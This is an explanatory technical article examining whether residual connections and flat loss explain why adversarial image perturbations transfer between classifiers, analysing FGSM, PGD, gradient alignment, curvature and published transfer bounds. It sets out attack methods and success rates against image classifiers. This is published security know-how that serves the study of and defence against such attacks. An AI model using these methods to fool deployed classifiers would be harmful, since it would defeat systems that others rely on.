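# Loss-landscape geometry, residual connections and the transfer of adversarial examples

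## What is the claim that flat loss explains transfer?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The attacker adds a pattern that a person would barely notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives a wrong label. The attacker normally needs full access to a network to compute the pattern, but a pattern computed on one network, the surrogate model, often also fools a second network, the target model, which the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because companies usually keep the classifiers they deploy secret, and transfer can let an attacker fool a classifier without access to it.

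One explanation of transfer is that residual connections make the loss flat around ordinary images, and that a flat loss leads to perturbations that do not depend on the details of one network. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Residual connections, which many image classifiers contain, carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the block's output. Both parts of the explanation sound plausible, but "flat" has several meanings in this literature, and whether the explanation holds depends on which one is meant.

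*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, examples built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a similar network with 100 units per layer err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused no errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gave the first explanation of transfer, which was that networks behave almost linearly in their inputs, whatever their architecture.

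### Making and scoring an adversarial example

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let ℓ(x) be the surrogate's loss at x, with the correct label and the network's weights held fixed. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes ℓ(x + δ) large without changing any pixel by more than a perturbation budget ε. This budget limits the L∞ norm of δ, which is the size of its largest single change. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and give ε = 16/255 as common practice, so no pixel changes by more than 16 of its 255 brightness steps.

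The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists the slope of the loss for each pixel. For small changes the loss grows by about ∇ℓ(x)·δ, and the budget allows the largest growth when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

The predicted growth is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny slopes can add up to a large change in the output. The formula for the perturbation uses only the sign of each slope.

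Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. A typical setting is ten steps of size 2/255.

Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the images, and an iterative version of FGSM, closely related to PGD, fooled it on 99.6%. On VGG-16, which neither attack had used, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of the images and the iterative version on only 36.5%. Researchers often say that the iterative attack overfits the surrogate. The flat-loss claim is one attempt to identify the property of a surrogate that prevents this.

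The score in all such experiments is the transfer success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Papers differ on which images they count. Suppose a target labels 80% of the clean images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify a quarter of those. Over all images, the success rate is 40%, because the 20% that the target already got wrong also count as successes (assuming they stay wrong). Over only the images that the target had classified correctly, the rate is 25%. A third convention keeps only images that surrogate and target both classify correctly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, also require that the adversarial example fool both networks.

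Even with the counting rule fixed, absolute success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, used two software libraries to run nominally the same attack with the same surrogate and target. The success rate was 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. A gap of a few points between two surrogates is therefore meaningful only if both were tested in the same experiment.

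### Slope and curvature

The gradient describes how fast the loss rises at x. The Hessian H, the table of second derivatives, describes how the gradient itself changes: moving from x to x + δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. Together they give the standard approximation

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply, so the last term is at most ½λ times the squared length of δ. Zhang and colleagues define a model's smoothness as the average of the Hessian's dominant eigenvalue over natural data. Despite the name, a lower value means a smoother model.

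Flatness here means that the loss changes little nearby, and smoothness means that the gradient changes little nearby. Both are properties of a single network, whereas gradient alignment compares two. It is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients at the same image, so it equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Three distinctions

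The loss depends on both the image and the weights, and it can be flat in one and steep in the other. For example, suppose a toy network with two weights, a and b, computes a·b·x. It outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 100 and b = 0.01, so the loss as a function of the input is the same in both cases. But as a function of b, the loss is 100 times as steep in the second case and has 10,000 times the curvature. An attacker changes the image but not the weights, so only flatness in input space bears directly on an attack. Much of the literature on flat loss, however, is about weight space.

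The loss can also be flat at a clean input and steep at the adversarial example made from it, so evidence about flatness at one point is not evidence about flatness at the other. Consider a classifier with a single input that should answer "positive", and whose loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁵ˣ). At the clean input x = 1, the loss is 0.007 and very flat, with a slope of size 0.03. Suppose an attack pushes the input to x = −1, where the classifier answers "negative". There the loss and the size of its slope are both about 5.0. The claim examined here is about the natural loss, which is the loss at and near clean inputs. Other work studies the loss around the finished adversarial example. For instance, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) builds on reports that examples lying in flat regions transfer better. (The "residual" in that title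 refers to a difference between gradients, not to residual connections.)

A flat function has a small gradient, while a smooth one has a gradient that changes little from point to point. The function 100x is smooth but steep. Its slope is always 100, so FGSM would push the input the same way from any starting point. The function 0.001·sin(100x) is flat, since it never varies by more than 0.002 and its slope never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. But it isn't smooth, because the slope changes sign about every 0.03 units, so the direction of the FGSM step would depend on exactly where the attack began.

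For the claim about transfer, a steady gradient direction looks like the more promising reading of "flat". Multiplying a network's loss by 1/100 shrinks every slope a hundredfold but leaves the FGSM perturbation unchanged, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. A small gradient therefore cannot by itself make an FGSM example transfer better. The eigenvalue λ also shrinks a hundredfold, while the gradient's direction is unaffected, so a low λ does not prove that the direction is steady. How far the gradient turns over a step δ depends on the size of Hδ relative to the size of ∇ℓ(x).

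### Bending that second derivatives leave out

Most networks in these experiments use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, u) for an input u. Its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and its output scores are linear functions of the pixels within each region and bend only at the borders between regions.

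In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) write out a residual block whose derivative contains a diagonal matrix M, with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within a region where no ReLU switches, M is constant, so the ordinary second derivative is zero. At the border between regions, an entry of M jumps and the gradient jumps with it, so the second derivative does not exist there.

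The Hessian of the loss is still not zero, because the last step of a classifier turns the scores into probabilities, and that step is curved. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the Hessian inside a region is

H = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J

where J holds the slopes of the scores and p the predicted probabilities. This expression contains the curvature of the last step and nothing about how J changes from region to region. When the network is very confident, p lies almost entirely on one class, the bracket is close to zero, and the Hessian is tiny however many kinks lie within the attacker's budget. The simplest case of a kink is |x|, which two ReLUs can build as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet its slope flips from −1 to 1 there.

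To catch the kinks one has to compare gradients a finite distance apart. The local gradient consistency of Jiang and Chen does this at the clean input:

LGC(x) = (1/K) Σₖ cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + ξₖ) )

Each ξₖ is random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel, and K is the number of noisy neighbours. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way at every neighbour. The cosine ignores the gradient's size, so the value measures only how steady its direction is. Jiang and Chen measured 0.84 for VGG-16, 0.83 for ResNet-18, 0.74 for DenseNet-121 and 0.64 for ResNet-50, using five neighbours for each of 200 photographs from ImageNet, the standard large image collection. The values vary by about 0.02 between runs.

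VGG-16 is the only one of these four networks without skip connections, and its gradient is at least as steady as any of the others. This counts against the idea that residual connections smooth the loss, but only weakly, because the four networks also differ in depth and many other ways. Training seems to matter a great deal. Two ResNet-50 models both scored 0.98 after adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, with or without clean images. The measure's noise reaches only one sixteenth of the usual budget, so a gradient that is steady over that distance may still change direction before the attack ends.

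### The residual block and the chain of claims

A residual block takes an input z and outputs z + f(z). The part f(z), usually two or three layers, is the residual branch, and the link that carries z past it is the residual connection (many papers say skip connection). Treating z as a single number for simplicity, the derivative of the block is 1 + f′(z). By the chain rule, the gradient that travels back through three blocks in a row picks up the factor

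(1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

This multiplies out into eight terms, one for each route through the blocks. The route that skips every branch contributes exactly 1. Without the residual connections, only the product f₃′f₂′f₁′ would remain. The 1 does not vary with the image, which is a reason to suspect that residual connections steady the gradient. This is not proof, because the other seven terms still contain all the kinks of the branches.

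The explanation of transfer can now be put as three statements:

1. Residual connections flatten the natural loss in input space.
2. A flat natural loss on the surrogate makes the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer.
3. This is why adversarial examples from residual networks transfer.

The links come from separate papers. The usual reference for the first is *Visualizing the loss landscape of neural nets*, which plots the loss in weight space for networks with and without skip connections. For the second, Zhang and colleagues connect a surrogate's smoothness in input space with transfer, but they treat gradient alignment as equally important and find that the two can conflict. The observation behind the third comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), who found in *Skip Connections Matter* that an attack transfers better when it favours the gradient through the skip connections. Their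 explanation is that skip connections expose more transferable information, and it does not involve flat loss. A longer version, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), adds a theoretical account in which the favoured gradient points more directly away from the distribution of the training data.

Evidence for each statement separately does not establish the whole explanation. If the first holds only in weight space and the second only in input space, they concern different kinds of flatness and cannot be combined. Even if both hold in input space, the flattening might be too slight to change the success rate by much. Examples from residual networks might also transfer well for some other reason, which would make the third statement false even if the first two were true. A clean test would compare surrogates that differ only in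 their residual connections, measure how smooth the natural loss is in input space, and check whether any advantage in transfer disappears between surrogates of equal smoothness.

The chain could be meant to explain either why transfer exists at all or why some surrogates produce more transferable examples than others. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) discusses these two questions under separate headings. For the origin of transfer, it lists near-linear behaviour, overlap between the directions that fool different models, and shared reliance on fragile features of the data. For what affects transfer, it lists the type of model, the strength of the attack, and whether the attacker aims for a particular wrong label. Neither list includes flat loss or residual connections.

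The full chain, from residual connections to flat loss to transfer, can't explain why transfer exists. Adversarial examples transferred between the MNIST models of Szegedy and colleagues, which had no residual connections. This objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that flat loss, whatever its origin, makes transfer possible.

Differences between surrogates in the same experiment give an early hint in favour of the second link. Two of the surrogates were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Small weights make a linear classifier's loss change slowly with the input. Examples from the classifier with very heavy weight decay fooled the two sigmoid networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, compared with 2% and 3.9% for the classifier with very light weight decay. But fooling the heavily penalised classifier also took perturbations more than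 twice as large on average (0.14 against 0.062), and larger perturbations tend to transfer better whatever surrogate they come from. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the flatter loss from that of the larger perturbations.

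## Why would a smooth loss help an attack transfer?

The attacker computes a perturbation from the surrogate's loss, but whether the attack works depends on the target's loss, so a theory of transfer has to connect the two. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) does this for the simplest case, in which both losses increase linearly from the clean image.

### Two gradients and the angle between them

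Let s be the surrogate's gradient at a clean image and t the target's gradient at the same image. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·t. The attacker doesn't know t and picks the δ that is best for the surrogate. If the budget limits the ordinary length of δ (its L2 norm) to ε, the best choice is to go the full length ε in the direction of s, so δ = ε·s/‖s‖. The target's loss then grows by about

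δ·t = ε · (s·t)/‖s‖ = ε · ‖t‖ · cos(s, t)

An attacker with full access to the target would move along t instead and gain ε·‖t‖. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of that gain that a transferred perturbation achieves. With an alignment of 0.3, the transferred perturbation gains 30% as much as one made on the target itself.

For the more common L∞ budget, the surrogate's best perturbation is ε·sign(s). Each pixel's change raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if they have opposite signs. If the signs match on pixels that account for 60% of the target's total absolute slope, the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the full-access gain.

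The length of the surrogate's gradient s cancels, so at this level of approximation a flatter surrogate helps neither an L2 attack nor FGSM. The length of the target's gradient t remains, so any perturbation, including a transferred one, raises the target's loss less when t is small. If residual connections flattened the loss of both surrogates and targets, then this formula would predict less transfer, unless the gradients also became better aligned.

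The formula has no curvature term because its derivation assumes there is no curvature. It evaluates both gradients at the clean image, so its prediction is accurate only if they stay roughly the same along the whole of δ. Smoothness makes the prediction reliable, but does not by itself increase the alignment.

### Variance, and a test on handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variability of the loss landscape, which does not come out of the derivation. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a fixed image when the surrogate is trained repeatedly on different samples from the same source. If the variability is high, the surrogate's loss depends heavily on which training images it happened to get, and an attack that exploits quirks of that sample is unlikely to work on a network trained on other images. Despite its name, this quantity compares several trained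 networks at the same point and does not measure how flat the loss is around that point.

A linear classifier shows how such variance could lower alignment. Suppose its weight vector is the sum of a common part of length 1, which every training set produces, and an accidental part of length n, and that the accidental parts of the surrogate and target are perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The alignment is then 1/(1 + n²), or 0.5 when n = 1. Removing the accidental part from the surrogate alone raises the alignment to 1/√(1 + n²), or 0.71.

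Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on MNIST89, the images of eights and nines from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images with L2 budgets of up to 5, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Five of their learning algorithms have gradients to attack:

- linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible
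- SVMs with curved boundaries
- logistic regression
- ridge regression
- ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units

A sixth, the random forest, has no gradients and served only as a target. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each algorithm. The ReLU networks, for example, had weight decay of 0 and 0.01.

Within each of the five algorithms, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack at a budget of 1. All five p-values were below 0.01, which a two-sided binomial test with ten repetitions gives only if the same version does better in all ten. Between algorithms, gradient size predicted vulnerability poorly. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

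The strongly regularised versions were also better surrogates, in that their adversarial examples fooled the targets more often, again with p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms. Their loss also varied less between training sets. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the error a transferred attack caused, relative to the error from a direct attack on the same target. The main pattern held in a second experiment, on Android malware, where comparisons of surrogates gave p-values of at most 0.02.

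This is better evidence than the comparison of linear surrogates by Szegedy and colleagues, because every attack had the same budget. But it doesn't show that smoothness helps transfer, even though regularisation tends to make a model smoother. Three of the five algorithms are linear, and the loss that Demontis and colleagues attacked was the classifier's score with its sign reversed. For a linear classifier, this loss has no curvature in input space, however weak the regularisation. The formula above is then exact, apart from the clipping of pixels to their legal range, and alignment is the only quantity in it that depends on the surrogate. So in these three cases regularisation must have improved transfer through alignment. For the networks and the curved SVMs, lower curvature may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of alignment.

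The variance also depends on the scale of the surrogate's scores. Dividing the scores by 100 divides the variance by 10,000 but leaves the attack unchanged. Strong regularisation shrinks scores, so it can lower the variance partly through scale. Low variance also doesn't always help. When Demontis and colleagues corrupted the training data instead of the test images, SVM surrogates with higher variance did better.

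### Flatness that comes from confidence alone

Attackers of neural networks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, whose two-class form is the logistic loss. Let m be the margin, meaning the classifier's score with its sign set so that a positive value is a correct answer. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the image is the gradient of the margin multiplied by

−1/(1 + eᵐ)

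The size of this factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so a confident classifier has an almost flat natural loss. But the factor rescales every pixel's slope equally, so it does not change the first step of the attack.

Scaling up a classifier's weights is an easy way to produce this kind of flatness. For example, if a linear classifier with no constant term has an image at margin 1, multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the margin to 10. The gradient of the natural loss at that image shrinks by a factor of about 590, and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian shrinks by a factor of about 43. But the boundary between the classes does not move, so exactly the same perturbations fool the classifier. Demontis and colleagues measured steepness on the raw score instead, and by that measure the classifier becomes ten times steeper.

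Something that ignores the scale would be more useful. For a linear target it is the distance D from the image to the boundary, which equals the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. A transferred L2 perturbation of length ε moves the image a distance ε·cos(s, t) towards the boundary, so it succeeds exactly when

cos(s, t) > D/ε

An image at distance 1 from the boundary, attacked with a budget of 2, needs an alignment above 0.5 for the attack to succeed. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. A target with a small gradient is harder to fool only if its images also lie further from the boundary, and confidence alone doesn't move them further away. The earlier prediction about flat targets therefore holds for the rise in the loss but not necessarily for the change in label. A small gradient or Hessian eigenvalue at clean images may also show only that the network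 fits them well.

### How curvature can mislead an attack

For curvature to affect transfer, the attack has to go far enough for the gradient to turn. An example with two input values shows what can then happen. Let the perturbation be (d₁, d₂), with an L2 budget of 1, and suppose that the losses rise by

target: d₁

surrogate: d₁ + 0.5·d₂ + (h/2)·d₂²

Both losses rise along d₁. The surrogate's loss also slopes along d₂, while the target's does not, and h is the curvature of the surrogate's loss along d₂. At the clean input, the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate's is (1, 0.5), so their alignment, measured by cosine similarity, is 0.89 for any h.

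If h = 0, the best perturbation for the surrogate is (0.89, 0.45). It raises the surrogate's loss by 1.12 and the target's by 0.89, as the first-order formula predicts. If h = 4, the surrogate's loss curves upwards along d₂, and the perturbation that maximises it is about (0.22, 0.98). This raises the surrogate's loss by 2.61 but the target's by only 0.22, because the perturbation lies nearly all along d₂, where the target's loss does not rise.

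A single step along the initial gradient avoids this. It goes to (0.89, 0.45) for any h and still gains 0.89 on the target, although it gains only 1.52 on the surrogate, well short of 2.61. The single step is therefore the weaker attack on the surrogate but the stronger one on the target. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared FGSM with its iterative version.

The result reverses if the two networks share the curvature. Add 2·d₂² to the target's gain, which is the same bend that the surrogate has when h = 4:

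| Surrogate and attack | Gain on surrogate | Gain on straight target | Gain on target with the same bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0, best perturbation | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| h = 4, single gradient step | 1.52 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| h = 4, best perturbation | 2.61 | 0.22 | 2.12 |

On the bent target, the perturbation optimised on the curved surrogate gains 2.12, almost the maximum possible within the budget. The smooth surrogate, with h = 0, is now the worse choice. Curvature hurts transfer when it is specific to the surrogate and the attack goes far enough to exploit it.

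The gradient turns more over a longer step, so the size of the budget matters. With h = 4, the optimised perturbation achieves 80% of the largest possible gain on the straight target at a budget of 0.1, but only 22% at a budget of 1. The sign of the curvature also matters. With h = −4, the surrogate's loss bends downwards along d₂, so the attack soon stops gaining from moving in that direction. Its best perturbation then gains 0.995 on the straight target, more than the smooth surrogate achieves. A large negative Hessian eigenvalue can therefore be harmless, or even useful to the attacker.

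### A lower bound on transfer

These examples leave open whether smoothness guarantees any transfer between real networks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to study surrogates. A transfer counts here only if both networks label the clean image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. In the notation of this section, the bound is

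P(transfer) ≥ 1 − q − eₛ − eₜ − [ ε(1 + q) − (1 − q)(cₛ − ε√(2 − 2ρ)) ] / (ε − cₜ)

It applies only if cₜ is smaller than ε. The simpler quantities in it are:

- ε, the L2 budget
- q, the largest share of images on which the attack may fail against the surrogate
- eₛ and eₜ, the error rates of surrogate and target on clean images
- ρ, the lowest gradient alignment at any image in the data

The other two contain the curvature:

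cₛ = lowest value over the data of [ Wₛ(x + δ) − ℓₛ(x) − ½λₛε² ] / ‖∇ℓₛ(x)‖

cₜ = highest value over the data of [ Wₜ(x + δ) − ℓₜ(x) + ½λₜε² ] / ‖∇ℓₜ(x)‖

Here ℓ is a network's loss for the correct label, and W is the lowest loss it assigns to any wrong label at the perturbed image. The network errs once its loss for the correct label exceeds W, so a successful attack must raise that loss by more than W − ℓ. The subscripts s and t stand for surrogate and target, and λ is an upper bound on the curvature.

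The proof begins by subtracting from one the probability of each way the transfer can fail: either network may misclassify the clean image, the attack may fail on the surrogate, or it may fail on the target. Only the last probability is hard to estimate, and the proof estimates it in three steps.

Suppose first that a perturbation fools the surrogate. It must raise the surrogate's loss by at least Wₛ − ℓₛ. Curvature can contribute at most ½λₛε² of that rise, so movement along the surrogate's gradient must contribute at least the rest. Dividing this remainder by the length of the gradient gives a distance, and cₛ is the smallest such distance over all images. The surrogate's curvature enters the argument only through cₛ. A strongly curved surrogate has a low cₛ because a perturbation can fool it while hardly following its gradient, as the attack on the surrogate with h = 4 did.

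The next step derives a similar bound for the target. If the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients is ρ, the unit vectors along those gradients are √(2 − 2ρ) apart. A perturbation of length ε that moves at least cₛ along the surrogate's gradient therefore moves at least cₛ − ε√(2 − 2ρ) along the target's. This step doesn't depend on either network's curvature.

The last step of the argument concerns the target, whose loss must rise by Wₜ − ℓₜ. In the worst case, the target's curvature reduces the increase in loss by ½λₜε², but the distance cₜ is long enough to fool the target even then. The target's curvature enters the argument only here, and it weakens the guarantee.

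Zhang and colleagues infer from this that smoother models might be better surrogates, because a lower λₛ raises cₛ and therefore the bound. The proof supports that direction of effect when the target and everything else about the surrogate are held fixed. But cₛ depends on λₛ only relative to the surrogate's gradient, so rescaling the surrogate's loss doesn't change cₛ. A higher guaranteed minimum also doesn't show that actual transfer rises, so Zhang and colleagues tested that with training experiments.

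### How much the bound guarantees

If cₛ − ε√(2 − 2ρ) is at least cₜ, the three steps already show that every perturbation that fools the surrogate also fools the target, at least among images that both networks label correctly. The published proof takes a further step through average distances, which produces the fraction in the formula. Rearranging the formula shows that it exceeds zero only if

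cₛ − ε√(2 − 2ρ) > cₜ + 2qε/(1 − q)

This condition is stricter than the one just given, so the bound is positive only when transfer from surrogate to target is already certain. In the usual case, where some examples transfer and others don't, the bound gives no guarantee.

The condition also requires the two gradients to be well aligned. A perturbation cannot cover more distance than its own length, so cₛ is at most ε. And cₜ is positive if, for even one image, the target's confidence in its top wrong class after the attack is lower than its confidence in the right class was before. In that case √(2 − 2ρ) must be below 1, so ρ must exceed 0.5. This means the two gradients must be less than 60 degrees apart at every image in the data, whatever the budget. A single image with gradients at right angles makes the bound vacuous, even if the average alignment is high.

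Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both argue that cₜ is small because the target's gradient is relatively large, but a confident network's gradient is tiny. Suppose the surrogate and target are the same linear classifier, with a weight vector of length 10, and every image has a margin of 10. An L2 budget of 1.5 lowers the margin to −5, so every attack succeeds and every example transfers. The alignment is 1. If curvature is measured at the clean images, as Zhang and colleagues define it, cₜ is about 26. The bound requires cₜ to be below 1.5, so it does not apply.

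Larger budgets make this worse, because the curvature term in cₜ grows with ε². The usual L∞ budget of 16/255 on an image with 150,528 values allows an L2 length of up to 24.3. At that length, the curvature term alone uses up the budget unless λₜ is below about 8% of the length of the target's gradient. Under the logistic loss, that ratio is at least 41% for a linear classifier if a perturbation of this length can move an input from a margin of 10 to the decision boundary.

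The adapted version also has a gap. Yang and colleagues define smoothness by a constant β, which limits how fast the gradient can change between any two points. That makes the proof valid, but no finite β exists for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at the kinks. Zhang and colleagues replace β with the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at clean images, which researchers can estimate. However, the proof depends on the curvature at points between the clean image and the adversarial example, which can be far higher. In the linear example, it is 0.0045 at the clean images and 25 at the boundary. The clean-image value gives cₛ ≈ 3.4, which implies that any perturbation that fools the surrogate must have a length of at least 3.4, yet one of length 1.5 fools it. The valid limit of 25 gives cₛ ≈ −62,000, which is correct but too low to be useful.

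For ordinary networks, then, the bound is best read as an explanation of how the surrogate's curvature could affect transfer, not as an estimate of how much it does.

### Smoothness as a defence against transfer

Yang and colleagues wanted to build an ensemble, a group of networks that decide together, whose members do not share adversarial examples. They argued that adversarial examples transfer little between smooth networks whose gradients are at right angles. This is compatible with the claim that a flat loss helps transfer, because when neither loss has any curvature, the alignment of the gradients at the clean image determines whether an attack transfers. Attacks transfer reliably between smooth networks if the gradients are well aligned, but if they are at right angles, a perturbation that raises one network's loss does not raise the other's. Without smoothness, low alignment at the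 clean image is weak protection, because the gradients may align a short distance away.

Their formal support for this is an upper bound:

P(transfer) ≤ (average clean loss of surrogate + average clean loss of target) / [ L − εB(1 + √((1 + ρ′)/2)) − βε² ]

L is the lowest loss that either network assigns to a wrong label on clean images, B is the largest gradient, and ρ′ is the highest alignment anywhere. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. A smaller β or B lowers the bound. Alignment has little influence, since going from perfect alignment to right angles reduces the factor after εB only from 2 to 1.71. With perfect alignment, the surrogate and target could be the same network, and the formula would then limit the success of a direct attack. The bound therefore largely reflects how hard it is to fool flat, smooth networks at small budgets, whether the attack is direct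 or transferred.

Their experiments have the same ambiguity. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they attacked whole ensembles directly with 50 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.01. An ensemble trained only for low alignment between its members classified 0.0% of the adversarial examples correctly. Adding a penalty on the size of the members' gradients at the training images raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. Yang and colleagues call the neighbourhood penalty a smoothness loss, but it directly limits the size of the gradient and affects curvature only indirectly. It may also make each member individually harder to fool, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show how much of the protection came from reduced transfer.

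## Do residual connections flatten the loss, and in which space?

The surrogate's smoothness is an assumption in the theory of transfer. According to the flat-loss explanation, that smoothness comes from residual connections. The usual evidence is a set of plots in *Visualizing the loss landscape of neural nets*, by Hao Li and four co-authors, which show the loss as a function of the weights. Evidence about the loss as a function of the image is more limited and supports a narrower conclusion.

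### The loss as a function of the weights

Li and colleagues took a trained network with weights θ*, picked two random directions u and v in weight space, and plotted

Loss(θ* + a·u + b·v)

for a grid of numbers a and b. The loss is an average over a fixed set of images, so each point of the plot is a slightly different network tested on the same images.

Such plots mislead unless the directions have the right scale, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its apparent flatness without changing its outputs, as in the toy network a·b·x. Li and colleagues saw the problem in a nine-layer VGG network that they trained with small and with large batches of images. Without weight decay the small-batch solution looked flatter, and with weight decay the large-batch solution did, although the small-batch network made fewer test errors both times. Their remedy is filter normalisation.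 It gives each filter in the random direction (a filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel) the same length as the matching filter in the network:

uᵢⱼ ← uᵢⱼ · ‖θᵢⱼ‖ / ‖uᵢⱼ‖

Here i indexes the layers and j indexes the filters within a layer. A step of 0.1 along u changes every filter by a tenth of its length.

Li and colleagues trained residual networks of three depths on CIFAR-10, along with copies from which they had removed the skip connections:

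| Layers | Test error with skip connections | Test error without | Weight-space plot without skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.37% | 8.18% | a fairly regular bowl |
| 56 | 5.89% | 13.31% | strongly non-convex |
| 110 | 5.79% | 16.44% | more irregular still, and steep in all plotted directions |

With skip connections, the plots stayed bowl-shaped at every depth. The contour where the loss equals 0.1 had almost the same width and shape at 20 layers as at 110.

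A plot in two random directions could hide a few negative curvatures among many positive ones, because each curvature it shows is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions. Li and colleagues therefore computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full weight-space Hessian at each point of the plot and mapped the ratio |λmin/λmax|. The negative eigenvalues were insignificant where the surface looked convex and large where it looked chaotic. For DenseNet-121, which has a different kind of skip connection, the ratio stayed below 1% over a large region.

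There is good evidence that residual connections flatten the loss in weight space, at least for deep networks. At 20 layers they made little visible difference, and ResNet-18, a common surrogate, is about that deep. Networks with more filters per layer also had flatter minima. The deeper networks without skip connections also needed a lower initial learning rate (0.01 instead of 0.1), so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture, and the lower rate may affect where training ends up.

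Even within weight space, whether skip connections flatten the loss depends on how flatness is measured. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues in fully connected networks during training. Plain networks had the most degenerate Hessians, meaning the most directions in which the loss barely curves, while networks with skip connections between all pairs of layers had the least degenerate. By this measure, skip connections remove flat directions. This is compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues, who looked at the shape of the surface over a wide area and at its negative curvature, not at the number of eigenvalues near zero.

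### Does flatness in the weights carry over to the image?

Flatness in weight space should have some connection to flatness in input space. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then changing x by δ has the same effect as leaving x alone and changing W by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². So if that change to W barely affects the loss, the change to x barely affects it either.

But the plots do not test such changes. Li and colleagues moved the weights in random directions and averaged the loss over many images. The equivalent weight change is different for every image, and an attacker looks for the worst one. A random direction almost never resembles a chosen one. By a formula they quote, two random vectors with a million entries have a typical cosine of about 0.0008.

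*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared the loss in weight space and input space for two copies of the same residual network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Both classified about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.71%. In weight space, the loss plots of both networks were wide and flat, with no obvious difference. In input space, the ordinary network's loss had a small, sharp valley around the image, while the adversarially trained network's valley was wide. This visual comparison covers only one pair of networks, but that is enough to show that a residual network's loss can be flat in weight space and steep in input space. It doesn't rule out that some methods of flattening the weight-space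 loss, such as sharpness-aware training, also smooth the loss in input space.

*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) gives an algebraic reason why the loss's curvature in the weights and the output's sensitivity to the image often move together but need not. The main part of the weight-space Hessian contains the derivative of each layer with respect to its own weights, followed by the derivatives of the later layers with respect to their inputs. It does not contain the derivative of the first layer with respect to the image, which affects how strongly the output responds to the image.

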